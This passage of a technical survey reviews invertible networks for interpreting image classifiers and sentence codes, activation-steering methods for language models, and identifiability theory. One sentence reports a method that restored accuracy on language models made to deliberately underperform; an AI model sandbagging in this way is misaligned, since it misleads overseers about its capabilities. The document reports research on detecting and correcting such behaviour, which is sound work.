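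A conditional invertible network, t, then separates the two. It works like StyleFlow, but its second input is z instead of the attribute labels. A small network first brings z to a convenient size, and every inner network in the coupling layers receives the result alongside its usual input. For a fixed z, t turns y into a vector v = t(y; z) of the same length, and t⁻¹(v; z) leads back to y. Training leaves the autoencoder and the model unchanged and minimises

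loss(y, z) = ½‖t(y; z)‖² − log |det t′(y; z)|

where t′ contains the derivatives with respect to y only. If training succeeds, v contains no information about z and describes only what z leaves open.

Visualising this for an image takes four steps:

1. Compute the model's code z = E(x).
2. Draw a vector v from a standard Gaussian.
3. Compute y = t⁻¹(v; z) and decode it to get the picture D(y).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new vectors v and the same z.

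Rombach and colleagues treat whatever stays constant across these pictures as information the model has kept, and whatever changes as information it has discarded.

Suppose y is a single number with mean m(z) and standard deviation s(z) among images with code z. Then t subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, and each sample is y = m(z) + s(z) · v. If z determines y almost exactly, s(z) is tiny and the samples look alike. If z contains no information about y, the samples vary as much as the whole dataset. The length of v is the same in both cases, so only the spread of the samples shows how much information the model has dropped. A noisy encoder again keeps s(z) from shrinking to zero.

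The second invertible network is an interpretation map T, trained with the pair loss as before, but it translates y instead of z. It turns each sample into named factors, so one can measure how much the digit or colour varies while z stays fixed. One can also change a factor, decode the result and run the new picture through the model. Unlike the response analysis of ResNet-50, this gives a picture that a person can check.

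However, the samples cannot show anything that A drops. At this image size, an early stage of ResNet-101 has 65,536 numbers, 512 times as many as y. If that stage keeps the pores of a face and A doesn't, readers can't tell from the samples that the stage kept them.

### Rebuilding images from AlexNet

Rombach and colleagues compared their samples with those of a direct inversion network, which learns to turn z directly into a single image. They trained both on animal photographs and computed the FID for five stages of AlexNet.

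| Stage of AlexNet | Sampling with t | Direct inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 23.6 | 25.2 |
| First fully connected layer | 24.3 | 24.9 |
| Second fully connected layer | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| Class scores | 26.4 | 36.1 |
| Class probabilities | 27.4 | 352.6 |

They attribute the difference to invariances. A code that contains little more than "wolf" fits thousands of wolf pictures, and a network that must output only one produces artefacts. This plausibly explains why the gap grows down to the class scores. It can't explain the jump to 352.6 when the scores are turned into probabilities, because in exact arithmetic the scores can be recovered from the probabilities, up to one constant added to all of them. But most of the probabilities are extremely close to zero, and the inversion network probably could not use such small differences.

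The comparison also doesn't test whether the samples match the code. If t ignored z and produced a random animal every time, its FID could still be good. Running each sample through AlexNet and comparing its code with the original z would test this, but *Making Sense of CNNs* doesn't report such a test.

### FaceNet and glasses

FaceNet is a face recognition network that gives photographs of the same person similar codes. At several layers, Rombach and colleagues drew 250 samples for each of 100 images and measured how much the sampled pictures varied. The variance grew roughly exponentially with depth, which suggests that FaceNet discards most information in its last layers. Head pose varied more at deeper layers, as one would hope. Glasses remained visible at every layer, and the researchers conclude that FaceNet treats them as part of a person's identity.

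Constancy alone does not justify this conclusion, because the samples come from the distribution of y given z in the training data. A property therefore also stays constant if it merely correlates with something in the code. In the imagined collection of faces, for example, no woman has a beard. If a model's code contains only gender, samples for a woman's code will never have a beard, even though the model hasn't encoded the absence of one. Drawing a beard on her photograph would not change the code.

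A correlation between glasses and age or gender is not enough to explain why the samples keep the glasses. Few people in CelebA wear glasses, so if the code contained only age and gender, only a minority of the samples would have them. A correlation with identity is harder to rule out. CelebA has many photographs of each celebrity, and t could have learned that a certain person nearly always wears glasses. The samples at FaceNet's last layer might then keep the glasses because the code identifies the person.

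Editing the input avoids this problem because it changes the glasses themselves. Rombach and colleagues replaced one factor of T(y) at a time with its value from another face, decoded the result into a picture, and measured how far FaceNet's output for that picture differed from its output for the original photograph.

| Edited factor | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Gender | 1.061 |
| Glasses | 1.000 |
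| Age | 0.874 |
| Hair colour | 0.872 |
| Smiling | 0.833 |
| Beard | 0.803 |

They infer that FaceNet is particularly sensitive to gender and glasses. The ranking supports this, but the table doesn't give the distance for a face that the autoencoder rebuilds without any edit. That distance is probably large, because the average for beards is 0.803 even though the beard edits didn't visibly change women's faces. If rebuilding alone accounts for about 0.8, glasses add 0.2 and smiling adds almost nothing. The gender edits also changed hair length, so their score doesn't measure gender alone.

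The three researchers go further and suggest that FaceNet fails to recognise people who put on glasses. That would require the distance to exceed the threshold above which FaceNet classifies two photographs as showing different people, but they don't compare the two values.

In another experiment, they kept FaceNet unchanged but trained t on animal faces. The samples still resembled the animal in the input, to some extent even at the last layer, so a network trained only on people keeps some of what distinguishes one animal from another. The experiment also shows how much the pictures depend on the data used to train t. With the same network, one t produces human faces and the other produces animal faces, and neither could produce a car, even if a car had the same code.

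### Watching a classifier learn to ignore colour

Coloured digits avoid the problem of correlation, because their colours are random. *Making Sense of CNNs* follows SqueezeNet through 20 checkpoints between training steps 0 and 40,000. The autoencoder and T, which has factors for digit, foreground colour and background colour, stay the same throughout. Each checkpoint gets its own t, conditioned on a late convolutional layer. For factor k, the share of variance that the classifier's code explains is

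share_k = average over v of Var_x[ T_k(t⁻¹(v; E(x))) ] / Var_x,v[ T_k(t⁻¹(v; E(x))) ]

The numerator keeps v fixed and varies the image that supplies z. The denominator varies both.

Before any training, SqueezeNet's code mostly contains the background colour and, to a lesser degree, the foreground colour. This makes sense because colour is present in the pixels and the background covers more of them. The content changes abruptly between steps 10,000 and 15,000, and the digit's share rises along with the accuracy. The classifier drops the colours before its last layer, although it could have kept them until then and ignored them there.

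By step 36,000, the samples for a given code almost always show the right digit, whatever the value of v. Yet the code explains only 36.1% of the variance in the digit factor. By the law of total variance, the other 63.9% must come from v alone, so most of this factor's variation is unrelated to which digit it is. This fits the earlier bit counts. The increase in the digit's share is evidence that the classifier has learned the digits, but the final share greatly understates how well it has learned them.

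### Attacked cats

One can also use t to study adversarial examples. Rombach and colleagues altered a photograph of a Siamese cat so that ResNet-101 classified it as a mountain lion. They computed v from the original photograph, combined it with the code of the altered one and decoded the result. Any difference between this picture and the original must then come from the change in the code. Pictures decoded from early layers still showed the cat, while those from deeper layers increasingly resembled a mountain lion.

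They also measured the share of the variance in y that comes from v at four stages of the network. It was 11.8%, 7.2%, 49.6% and 84.8%, from the earliest stage to the class scores. The drop between the first two stages must be an estimation error, because later stages of a feedforward network such as ResNet-101 cannot recover a difference that an earlier stage has removed, as Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. The method must have overestimated the loss at the first stage or underestimated it at the second, by several percentage points in total. An error of that size is far too small to explain the rise to 84.8%.

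Rombach and colleagues conclude that increasing invariance makes the network vulnerable. Their evidence is that invariance and vulnerability both increase with depth. But the attack is designed to change the final output, so one would expect its effect to grow towards the output whether or not invariance plays a role.

### Textures and shapes

Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2018 that image classifiers trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture. To check this, Rombach and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and the other on stylised versions whose textures no longer indicate the class. They sampled images from each network's codes just before the last layer. For the ordinary network, the samples showed objects of the matching class when the input was a patch of pure texture, but were unrecognisable when stylisation had removed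 the original texture. For the network trained on stylised images, the samples showed recognisable objects when the input was a stylised picture or even a sketch.

The decoder was BigGAN, and t learned only from images BigGAN had generated. Such a decoder tends to draw whole objects even if the code encodes only fur. The samples therefore show which class the network associates most strongly with a texture patch, which the class scores would also show. They don't show that the network detects an animal in the patch.

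They also show at most that texture can be enough for recognition, and a network may still rely on shape in ordinary photographs. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, tested this by removing one cue at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after a filter smoothed the textures. It kept 83% when they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes such as ears and wheels. With the 6 by 6 grid, people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 trained with newer methods kept 62%.

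Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, but they didn't suppress the cues equally. By their own measures, this kind of filter leaves about half of the texture, while the fine shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape, so the 80% is too favourable to their conclusion. Still, the fine shuffle leaves texture intact by the same measures, so the drop to 28% is hard to reconcile with a network that depends mainly on texture.

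### Unnatural images with the same code

Rombach and colleagues deliberately exclude unnatural images, which are unlikely under the training data. This leaves out most of a network's invariances. Feather and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the activations at a chosen layer matched those of a photograph. They did this for ten image networks and asked people to sort the resulting images into 16 categories. People usually recognised the object in images matched at early layers. For the last layers, they did barely better than chance and many images looked like noise, although the networks still recognised them. *What Your Model Threw Away and Why You'll Want It Back* (2026) reports a similar effect for spherical images, which can be made unrecognisable without changing the classifier's prediction.

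Whether a network seems to ignore the same things as people can depend on which images the method allows. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021), Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues also changed noise until its code matched a photograph's, then asked people whether the result looked more like the photograph or the original noise. When the images were not constrained further, people chose the photograph only 5% of the time for a standard ResNet-50, but 99.5% of the time for one trained to resist adversarial attacks. Penalising unnatural-looking images made some colour patterns reappear in the standard network's images. Penalising similarity to the photograph made even the robust network's images unrecognisable.

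Natural samples are useful if a network will only ever receive ordinary photographs. For security, unnatural images matter too, because an attacker can choose any input. For example, even if all the samples generated from the code of a photo of someone wearing glasses also show glasses, an image with no face could still have the same code.

### Other generators

Later researchers have mostly replaced the autoencoder and the invertible network with a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image through many small corrections. In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) trained a diffusion model to generate images from a network's code. They also looked for what stays constant across samples, but unlike the earlier work, they checked how well the samples matched the original code. They encoded each sample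 and ranked real images by how close their codes were to the sample's. The image that supplied the original code had an average rank of about 1 for three of four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, and 1.16 for the fourth. Its average rank was 5.65 for a classifier trained with labels, so those samples matched less closely.

Bordes and colleagues also altered the input. When they turned a photograph grey or changed the object's size, the samples changed accordingly. Many had assumed that the codes of self-supervised networks were unaffected by such alterations, because these networks learn from altered copies of each image. This test gives better evidence than constancy alone, because the researchers changed the property themselves. The layers that are usually discarded after training had lost the colour information, and linear probes on them were about 10 percentage points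 less accurate. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (2023)* later used the same generator to inspect another network.

Bordes and colleagues repeated the adversarial experiment. With the classifier trained on labels, an attacked image of a dog turned into a lion, as in the earlier experiment. With self-supervised networks, it remained a dog until the attack was visible to the eye. The self-supervised networks' codes also retain more detail about the background and the object. This is consistent with a link between invariance and vulnerability, but the networks also differ in how they were trained.

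Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), in *FeatInv*, give more reason for caution about codes near the end of a classifier. They conditioned a diffusion model on the last layer of ResNet-50 that still has a spatial layout, and ResNet-50 assigned the same top class to the original image and the generated sample in 63% of cases. The rate was only 22% when they first averaged the layer over all positions, which gives the kind of code used in the texture experiment. An image with a different top class must have a different code, so at least 78% of those samples misrepresent what the network keeps. Their generator differs from t and BigGAN, and the rate for the texture experiment is unknown, but a realistic picture clearly does not prove that its code matches the original's.

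Neukirch and colleagues' samples for ResNet-50 also reproduced colours and textures much less accurately than their samples for two newer networks. They attribute this mainly to the networks' codes. If so, ResNet-50 discards a good deal of texture before its final layer, although it may keep the texture that helps identify the class.

The best-supported finding is that most information disappears late in the network. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) rebuilt images by adjusting pixels until the activations matched. In the lower and middle layers of VGG19, an older image classifier, they recovered the input accurately even after adding so much noise that the activations had a correlation of only 0.3 with the originals. They used no generator trained on other images, which could have filled in typical details, so the recovered detail must have come from the activations.

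## Invertible maps for sentence codes and language model activations

Editing a sentence factor by factor requires first deciding what its factors are. In *Learning Disentangled Semantic Spaces of Explanations via Invertible Neural Networks*, Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas took the factors from linguistics, where the parts of a sentence have semantic roles in relation to its predicate. In "animals require oxygen for survival", the predicate is the verb "require". "Animals" is ARG0, the label for the agent or cause, and "oxygen" is ARG1, the label for the thing affected. "Survival" has the role of purpose.

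A role-content cluster is the set of latent codes of all sentences in which a given word has a given role. ARG0-animals contains the code of the example sentence, but not the code of "a bird is a kind of animal", where "animal" has the role ARG2. Each code belongs to several clusters. The example's code is also in PRED-require and ARG1-oxygen.

The frozen model is an autoencoder in which BERT compresses a sentence into 32 numbers and GPT-2 reconstructs the sentence from them. The sentences are scientific explanations of about ten words. The interpretation map T has 10 blocks like those of Esser and colleagues, except that each coupling layer changes only half of the coordinates.

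### Pulling sentences towards a centre

Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas trained one map without labels, using the same unsupervised flow loss as for image codes. For another map, they replaced the standard Gaussian with a narrower one around the centre μ_c of the sentence's cluster c:

loss(z) = ‖T(z) − μ_c‖² / (2(1 − σ²)) − log |det T′(z)|

The best value of σ² was 0.6, which gives each cluster a target variance of 0.4 instead of 1. A coordinate at a distance of 1 from the centre adds 1.25 to the loss, while one at a distance of 0.5 adds only 0.31, so training pulls the sentence towards the centre. The paper describes minimising both objectives, but prints them with the opposite signs, as log-likelihoods to maximise, and omits the factor ½.

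The three researchers write that this training also maximises the distance between different clusters, but the loss has no term for this distance. The centres come from the autoencoder's codes, so training mainly tightens each cluster around an existing centre.

Some clusters were very small. The comparison without extra data had only 43 sentences with "human" as ARG0, for example. To enlarge each cluster to 3,000 sentences, the researchers used Optimus, a variational autoencoder that also combines BERT and GPT-2:

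1. Average the Optimus codes of two sentences that share the role and content.
2. Replace coordinates of the average with random values and decode the result.
3. Keep the new sentence if an automatic role labeller finds the required word in the required role.

To stay close to the original sentences, they drew only values with a "probability density" between 0.495 and 0.505. The density of a standard Gaussian never exceeds 0.4, so they probably meant cumulative probability, which puts the values within 0.013 of zero. If so, step 2 sets coordinates almost to zero and moves the code towards the centre of the whole space. The filter in step 3 checks roles but not whether sentences are true, so the ARG2-animal cluster gained the sentence "a hurricane is a kind of animal".

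### How well the clusters separate

Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas measured separation by training classifiers to predict a sentence's cluster from its code. The table shows the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier (kNN), which uses the closest codes, and a support vector machine (SVM), which fits a boundary between clusters.

| Clusters | Classifier | Optimus | Unsupervised map | Supervised map |
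|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four ARG0 words | kNN | 97.2% | 93.8% | 97.9% |
| | SVM | 97.0% | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| Four ARG1 words | kNN | 93.4% | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| | SVM | 95.1% | 95.3% | 95.9% |
| Four verbs | kNN | 91.1% | 86.9% | 92.2% |
| | SVM | 90.2% | 90.5% | 91.0% |
| Three verbs, original sentences only | kNN | 85.8% | 83.7% | 96.5% |
| | SVM | 87.6% | 95.4% | 96.7% |

The supervised map is best in every row, but its lead over Optimus on the enlarged data is small. For the four verbs, the SVM's advantage could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). The lead is much larger on the original sentences, perhaps because Optimus generated most of the added sentences and its codes suit them unusually well.

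Optimus is also a different model with different codes, so comparing the two maps is more informative. Both are invertible and translate the codes of the same frozen autoencoder, so their outputs contain the same information, and supervision can only make that information easier to use. On the enlarged data, supervision improved the kNN classifier by 4 to 5 percentage points but the SVM by less than 1, so a flexible boundary could already separate the clusters almost as well without it. Even these gains may be overstated, because the paper describes a split into training and test sentences for the classifiers but not for T, which is trained with the cluster labels.

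Another test sent 100 codes from each cluster through T and back, and counted how many of the decoded sentences kept the word in its role. The rate ranged from 86% to 100% for the ARG0 clusters but was about 80% for "require". The researchers take these rates as evidence of stable invertibility, but T⁻¹(T(z)) = z for any T, so any errors beyond rounding must come from the autoencoder or the role labeller. In one example, "humans produce offspring" came back unchanged from the autoencoder alone but became "humans eat plants" with the unsupervised map. This probably happened because the encoder draws each code at random, so the two runs started from different codes.

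### Walking from one sentence to another

The researchers also moved in a straight line between two translated codes and decoded a sentence at each step. One path led from "humans require freshwater for survival" to "animals require food to survive". With the supervised map, all ten sentences kept the verb "require". Eight did with the unsupervised map, seven with the autoencoder's own codes and five with Optimus, whose path included "humans convert food into animal prey". Across 200 pairs of sentences with a shared role and content, the supervised map also preserved that content best, especially for verbs.

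The smoothness score is the difference in meaning between the two end sentences divided by the sum of the differences between successive sentences. A perfectly direct path would score 1. Over 200 random pairs, the average was 0.282 for the supervised map, 0.259 for the autoencoder without any map, 0.251 for the unsupervised map and 0.220 for Optimus. The unsupervised map made the paths slightly less direct than the autoencoder alone, and the supervised map scored only 0.023 higher than the autoencoder. Even with supervision, the path is typically more than three times as long as a direct one.

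### Why clusters are weaker than factors

Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas define disentanglement as the separation of clusters, and they reserve no block of coordinates in T(z) for a role. A reader can tell which region a sentence is in but cannot swap the sentence's subject.

Suppose s is 1 for "animals" and −1 for "humans", and p is 1 for "require" and −1 for "eat". A map could output the two coordinates s + p and s − p. "Animals require" would be at (2, 0), "animals eat" at (0, 2), "humans require" at (0, −2) and "humans eat" at (−2, 0). A classifier could identify both the subject and the verb perfectly from these coordinates. But replacing the first coordinate of "animals require" with that of "humans eat" gives (−2, 0), which is "humans eat", so both the subject and the verb change.

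The supervised loss creates a conflict between roles. A sentence about animals requiring something has one centre for its subject and another for its verb, and T(z) cannot be at both. If training weighted the two equally, the best position would be halfway between them. If each role had its own block, the subject block could be at one centre and the verb block at the other.

One can still try to change a sentence's subject by moving from one cluster towards another, but this is the old method of adding a concept direction, and it doesn't keep the rest of the sentence fixed. Midway between ARG0-animal and ARG0-human, the decoder produced "animals eat humans", with the new word as the object instead of the subject.

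Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026), presents the same experiments with the same figures. It is more cautious about the Optimus codes that motivated them, noting that their role-content regions still overlap considerably. For some clusters, adding the codes of two sentences that share a role and content preserved the shared part less than half the time, which Zhang attributes to the small number of suitable sentences. Later chapters turn to other designs, including one that gives each token its own entry from a learned codebook and one that uses Qwen2.5-0.5B, a newer but small language model, as the decoder. The thesis uses the invertible map only with BERT and GPT-2.

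### Why researchers want more than a steering vector

A large language model spreads the information in a sentence across many more than 32 numbers. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, computes 3,584 numbers at each layer for every token, which is a word or part of one. Changing the subject in one token's activation may have little effect, because later layers can still get the old subject from the activations of earlier tokens.

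Most researchers who edit these activations want to change the model's behaviour without retraining it. They usually do this by adding a steering vector to the activations while the model generates text. The vector is usually the difference between the mean activations for texts with and without some behaviour. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why steering works for some behaviours and not others, using 36 sets of two-choice questions and Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences of individual examples pointed in similar directions and when the vector separated positive from negative examples well. Seven ways of writing the training prompts produced different vectors that worked about equally well.

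Braun concludes that a straight line is often too simple to capture how the model represents a behaviour. The correlations fit this explanation, but they would also appear if the model had no consistent representation of the behaviour. In that case, a curved path wouldn't help either.

In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared steering methods on AxBench, a benchmark in which a model must work a described concept into its answers. Another language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it incorporates the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. On Gemma-2 2B, difference-of-means vectors scored 0.178, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.731. Steering more strongly along the vector eventually ruined the answers.

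### Flows that steer

Jin and colleagues replaced the fixed vector with a learned velocity, v, that depends on the current activation h, the elapsed time t and a written description c of the concept. Their method, FLAS, takes three steps of the form

h_next = h + (d/3) · v(h, t, c)

where d sets the total duration and thus the strength. FLAS edits every token, and tokens can move in different directions. It learns from texts that express 16,000 different concepts, by making the frozen language model more likely to produce them.

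On 100 concepts absent from training, FLAS scored 1.015 with Gemma-2 2B, compared with 0.762 for prompting. With the 9B model, FLAS scored 1.113 and prompting scored 1.091. This difference may well be chance, since the 95% interval for the 2B result alone extends about 0.046 either way. A single-step version scored 0.837 on the 2B model, so most of the improvement over older vectors doesn't need a curved path, but adapting to each activation and taking several steps both seem to help. In a ten-step version, the early steps pointed in clearly different directions from the later ones.

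FLAS does not need an inverse. Its steps have the same form as the layers of an invertible residual network, but training does not constrain them enough to guarantee an inverse. FLAS moves an activation towards a concept the user describes, but it does not produce factors, so no coordinate measures how much of the concept was present beforehand.

In *UniSteer*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to the invertible maps used for images. They mix a real activation with Gaussian noise in varying proportions and train a network to predict the direction from the noise to the activation, given a written description. Following these directions turns noise into activations that fit the description. To edit an activation, they follow the directions back towards noise under the old description, usually stopping before pure noise, then forward again under the new one. The two-line edit in StyleFlow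 is similar but goes all the way to noise.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, UniSteer raised the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that were both truthful and informative from 85.9% to 90.8%. It scored 0.68 on AxBench, compared with 0.11 for a difference-of-means vector and 0.60 for a learned edit trained separately for each concept. But the AxBench edits amplified the description's effect 50- to 70-fold, with the factor tuned for each model. Amplification this strong departs far from the flow the network learned, so the edited activations may not resemble natural ones.

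UniSteer's inverse is only approximate because it follows the flow in finite steps, and its classifier depends on the resulting error. To decide whether a text is toxic, Shi and colleagues run its activation back and forth under "toxic" and under "non-toxic", and choose the label that restores it better. With an exact inverse, both labels would restore it perfectly and the classifier could not choose, so a better inverse could make this classifier worse. For a single step of size k from a to a′, the round trip is off by k · (v(a′) − v(a)), where v(a) and v(a′) are the velocities at the two ends of the step. The classifier therefore picks the label under which the velocity changes least. This was correct for 85% of texts with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 77% for the best alternative, so the error is informative.

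ODESteer, also from 2026, moves activations in several steps too. According to Jin and colleagues, it handles one attribute at a time and needs examples with and without that attribute. In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, it had the best TruthfulQA result on Llama-3.2-1B, 72.5% against 68.0% for UniSteer, but never scored above 0.10 on AxBench. In *Activation Flow*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) use a flow only to compute a single direction for one layer. Setting each activation's coordinate along that direction to a fixed value raised average accuracy from 5% to 85% on models made to underperform.

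| Method | Largest model tested | Inverse in practice | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised sentence map | BERT with GPT-2 | Exact apart from rounding | Labelled regions |
| FLAS | Gemma-2 9B | None used | Movement towards a described concept |
| UniSteer | Qwen2.5-7B | Approximate | Movement towards a described concept, and a score for each label |
| ODESteer | Qwen2.5-7B | None used | Movement towards one attribute |
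| Activation Flow | Llama-3-8B | None used | One steering direction |

The flows that respond to written descriptions have been tried on models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the newest of them from 2025. Sutter and colleagues also trained invertible maps on language models, but to match the activations to the variables of a chosen algorithm rather than to divide a whole code into named concepts. No one appears to have shown, for a current large language model, a factor space with a separate block for each concept and a residual for the rest. The harder problems are finding pairs of texts that share exactly one concept and editing that concept consistently across all the tokens that carry it. The width of the activations is probably a smaller obstacle, since Esser and colleagues already translated 2,048 numbers at once.

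## When training determines the factors and when it does not

Invertibility does not determine which coordinates of T(z) represent which concept, so training must. A model is identifiable if the data and the training objective allow only one solution, apart from harmless changes such as renumbering the factors. Interpretation maps trained with the unsupervised objective are not identifiable.

### Rotating smile and beard

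Suppose a map has found two perfect factors for faces, smile and beard, which are independent and each follow a standard Gaussian. Now add a layer that rotates them by 45 degrees:

u1 = (smile + beard) / √2

u2 = (smile − beard) / √2

The new coordinates u1 and u2 each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of smile and beard, which is zero. Because they are jointly Gaussian, they are therefore independent. The inverse is just as simple: smile = (u1 + u2) / √2 and beard = (u1 − u2) / √2.

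The two maps have the same loss on every face, not just on average. The squared norm is the same because u1² + u2² = smile² + beard², and the log-determinant is the same because a rotation doesn't change volume.

They behave differently in an edit. Suppose face A has smile 1 and beard −1, which gives u = (0, 1.41). Face B has smile 1 and beard 1, which gives u = (1.41, 0). Copying u1 from B to A produces (1.41, 1.41), which corresponds to smile 2 and beard 0. The edit doubled A's smile, although both faces had the same smile, and moved A's beard only halfway to B's.

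### The general results

The Gaussian looks the same from every angle, so training cannot determine the factors when they are mixed linearly. Independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent signals from their mixtures, succeeds on linear mixtures if the signals are not Gaussian. But Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that nonlinear mixtures have no unique solution, whatever the distribution.

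Requiring the factors to be independent does not determine them. If two numbers, y1 and y2, have any smooth joint distribution, we can replace y1 with its percentile in the whole dataset, and y2 with its percentile among examples with the same y1. The results are uniform and independent of each other. Starting with y2 instead generally gives a different independent pair, and so does mixing y1 and y2 first.

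Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version aimed at disentanglement. They assume at least two factors that are independent and have a probability density. There are then infinitely many invertible maps f that leave the joint distribution of the factors unchanged, although every output depends on every input:

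∂f_i / ∂u_j ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere

For uniform factors, one can build such a map by converting each factor to a Gaussian, rotating the pair, and converting back. With a 45-degree rotation, the values 0.84 and 0.50 become 1 and 0, rotate to 0.71 and 0.71, and return as 0.76 and 0.76.

A method that receives only images therefore cannot distinguish the true factors from the same factors transformed by f. If its output is disentangled with respect to one set, it is entangled with respect to the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even infinite data would not help. The theorem covers only independent factors, but Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones.

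Unsupervised training may still succeed if it happens to favour the right solution among many that fit equally well. Locatello and colleagues looked for such a tendency by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the strength of regularisation seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without labels. Their models were variational autoencoders, so the experiment applies less directly to flows than the theorem does.

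### What "independent components" can mean

Esser and colleagues write that their unsupervised objective yields independent components that a user can interpret after training. The components may well be independent, but infinitely many other coordinate systems also have independent components. If a user finds that changing coordinate 17 makes faces smile, they have learned something about that particular trained map. A map trained with another random seed might spread the smile over thirty coordinates. In *Making Sense of CNNs*, the same three researchers accept that one cannot reliably discover meaningful factors without supervision.

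What they actually do with the unsupervised map is mostly safe from rotations. Gaussian samples have the same distribution after a rotation R, and a concept direction v computed from averages rotates along with the codes:

T⁻¹( R⁻¹( R·T(z) + α·R·v ) ) = T⁻¹( T(z) + αv )

So the edited code is the same, and straight-line interpolations between two images are unaffected for the same reason. Some other changes also preserve the Gaussian but bend straight lines, such as rotating each vector by an angle that depends on its length. The clean interpolations therefore still depend on which solution training happens to reach.

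### Adding an observed variable

The factors become identifiable again if each example comes with a further observation c, such as a class label or a time, that changes their distribution. Suppose c records whether a photograph comes from a party or a passport office. Let smile have a variance of 4 in party photographs and 1 in passport photographs, while beard has a variance of 1 in both. After the 45-degree rotation, u1 and u2 each have a variance of 2.5 among the party photographs and a covariance of 1.5, so their correlation is 0.6. Requiring the factors to be independent within each group therefore rules out the rotation.

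If parties only raise the average smile, the label doesn't help determine the factors. With a mean smile of 2 and all variances equal to 1, the rotation moves the party average to (1.41, 1.41), which the model can learn, and the coordinates remain independent with a variance of 1.

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this idea into a theorem. They assume that the true factors f_1 to f_n are independent once c is known and that their distribution has the form

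p(f | c) = Π_i [ Q_i(f_i) / Z_i(c) ] · exp( Σ_j h_ij(f_i) · η_ij(c) )

The functions h_ij are k fixed statistics of each factor, Q_i is a fixed function, Z_i makes the probabilities add up to one, and c acts only through the parameters η_ij. For a Gaussian, the statistics are f_i and f_i², so k = 2. Two more conditions matter. Different factor values must produce different data, and c must take at least nk + 1 values that change the parameters in sufficiently different ways. Any learned factors u that fit the data perfectly then satisfy

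h(f) = A · h̃(u) + d

where h̃ contains the learned model's statistics, A is an invertible matrix and d a constant vector. With two or more statistics per factor and a sufficiently smooth mixture, A connects each learned factor to exactly one true factor. What remains free is the order of the factors and a separate rescaling of each, possibly nonlinear. The party example with changing averages is a proven exception, in which A can still be a rotation.

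A perfect fit is a demanding assumption. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists what the theory requires of a variational autoencoder, including an infinitely flexible model, infinite data and an optimiser that finds the global optimum. Khemakhem and colleagues still got good results with finite data. On simulated signals with five sources and 40 segments of 1,000 samples, their model's factors had an average correlation above 95% with the true ones, while three models without the extra variable failed. They also found an error in their proof and withdrew an earlier claim that the theorem covers discrete observations. This does not affect interpretation maps, because latent codes are continuous.

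### Finding the number of factors

A user rarely knows how many factors a code contains, and an invertible map always outputs as many coordinates as it receives. Sorrenson, Rother and Köthe (2020), in *Disentanglement by Nonlinear ICA with General Incompressible-flow Networks (GIN)*, extended the theorem to this case. If the true and learned factors are both Gaussian for each label, every true factor corresponds to exactly one learned coordinate:

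f_i = α_i · u_j + β_i

The remaining coordinates contain only noise that doesn't depend on the label. In practice, the map learns a mean μ_i(c) and a standard deviation σ_i(c) for every coordinate and label, and minimises

loss = Σ_i [ (u_i − μ_i(c))² / (2σ_i(c)²) + log σ_i(c) ]

There is no determinant term because the flow preserves volume. Its coupling layers can stretch some coordinates only by shrinking others in proportion. The theorem holds without this restriction, but the restriction makes a coordinate's standard deviation a useful measure of its importance.

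Sorrenson and colleagues combined two informative factors with eight dimensions of weak noise and passed the result through a random nonlinear network. The flow recovered both factors with five labels, the minimum the theorem requires for two Gaussian factors. It also recovered them with three, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but apparently not necessary. When the labeled groups overlapped too little, the flow tended to split one true factor across several coordinates, although more data could prevent this.

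On 240,000 handwritten digits, Sorrenson and colleagues found 22 informative coordinates, eight for global properties such as slant and width and 14 for local details. The theorem does not guarantee this result, because 22 Gaussian factors would require 45 labels. The ten digits provide only ten labels, which is enough for four factors. The other coordinates may still be meaningful, but the evidence is that their effects look sensible in pictures.

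### What the pair loss determines

Training pairs are another way to exclude the rotation. Let smile and beard each have a one-coordinate factor, and rotate them by an angle θ. On smile pairs, the correlation between partners in the smile factor drops from ρ to ρ·cos²θ, which raises the average pair loss by

ρ² · sin²θ / (1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.9, a 45-degree rotation raises the loss by 2.13 per pair. Only θ = 0 and θ = 180 degrees leave it unchanged, so only the signs remain undetermined.

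Inside a larger factor, rotations are free. If a and b are now the shared blocks of two partners, rotating both by R gives

‖R·b − ρ·R·a‖² = ‖b − ρ·a‖²

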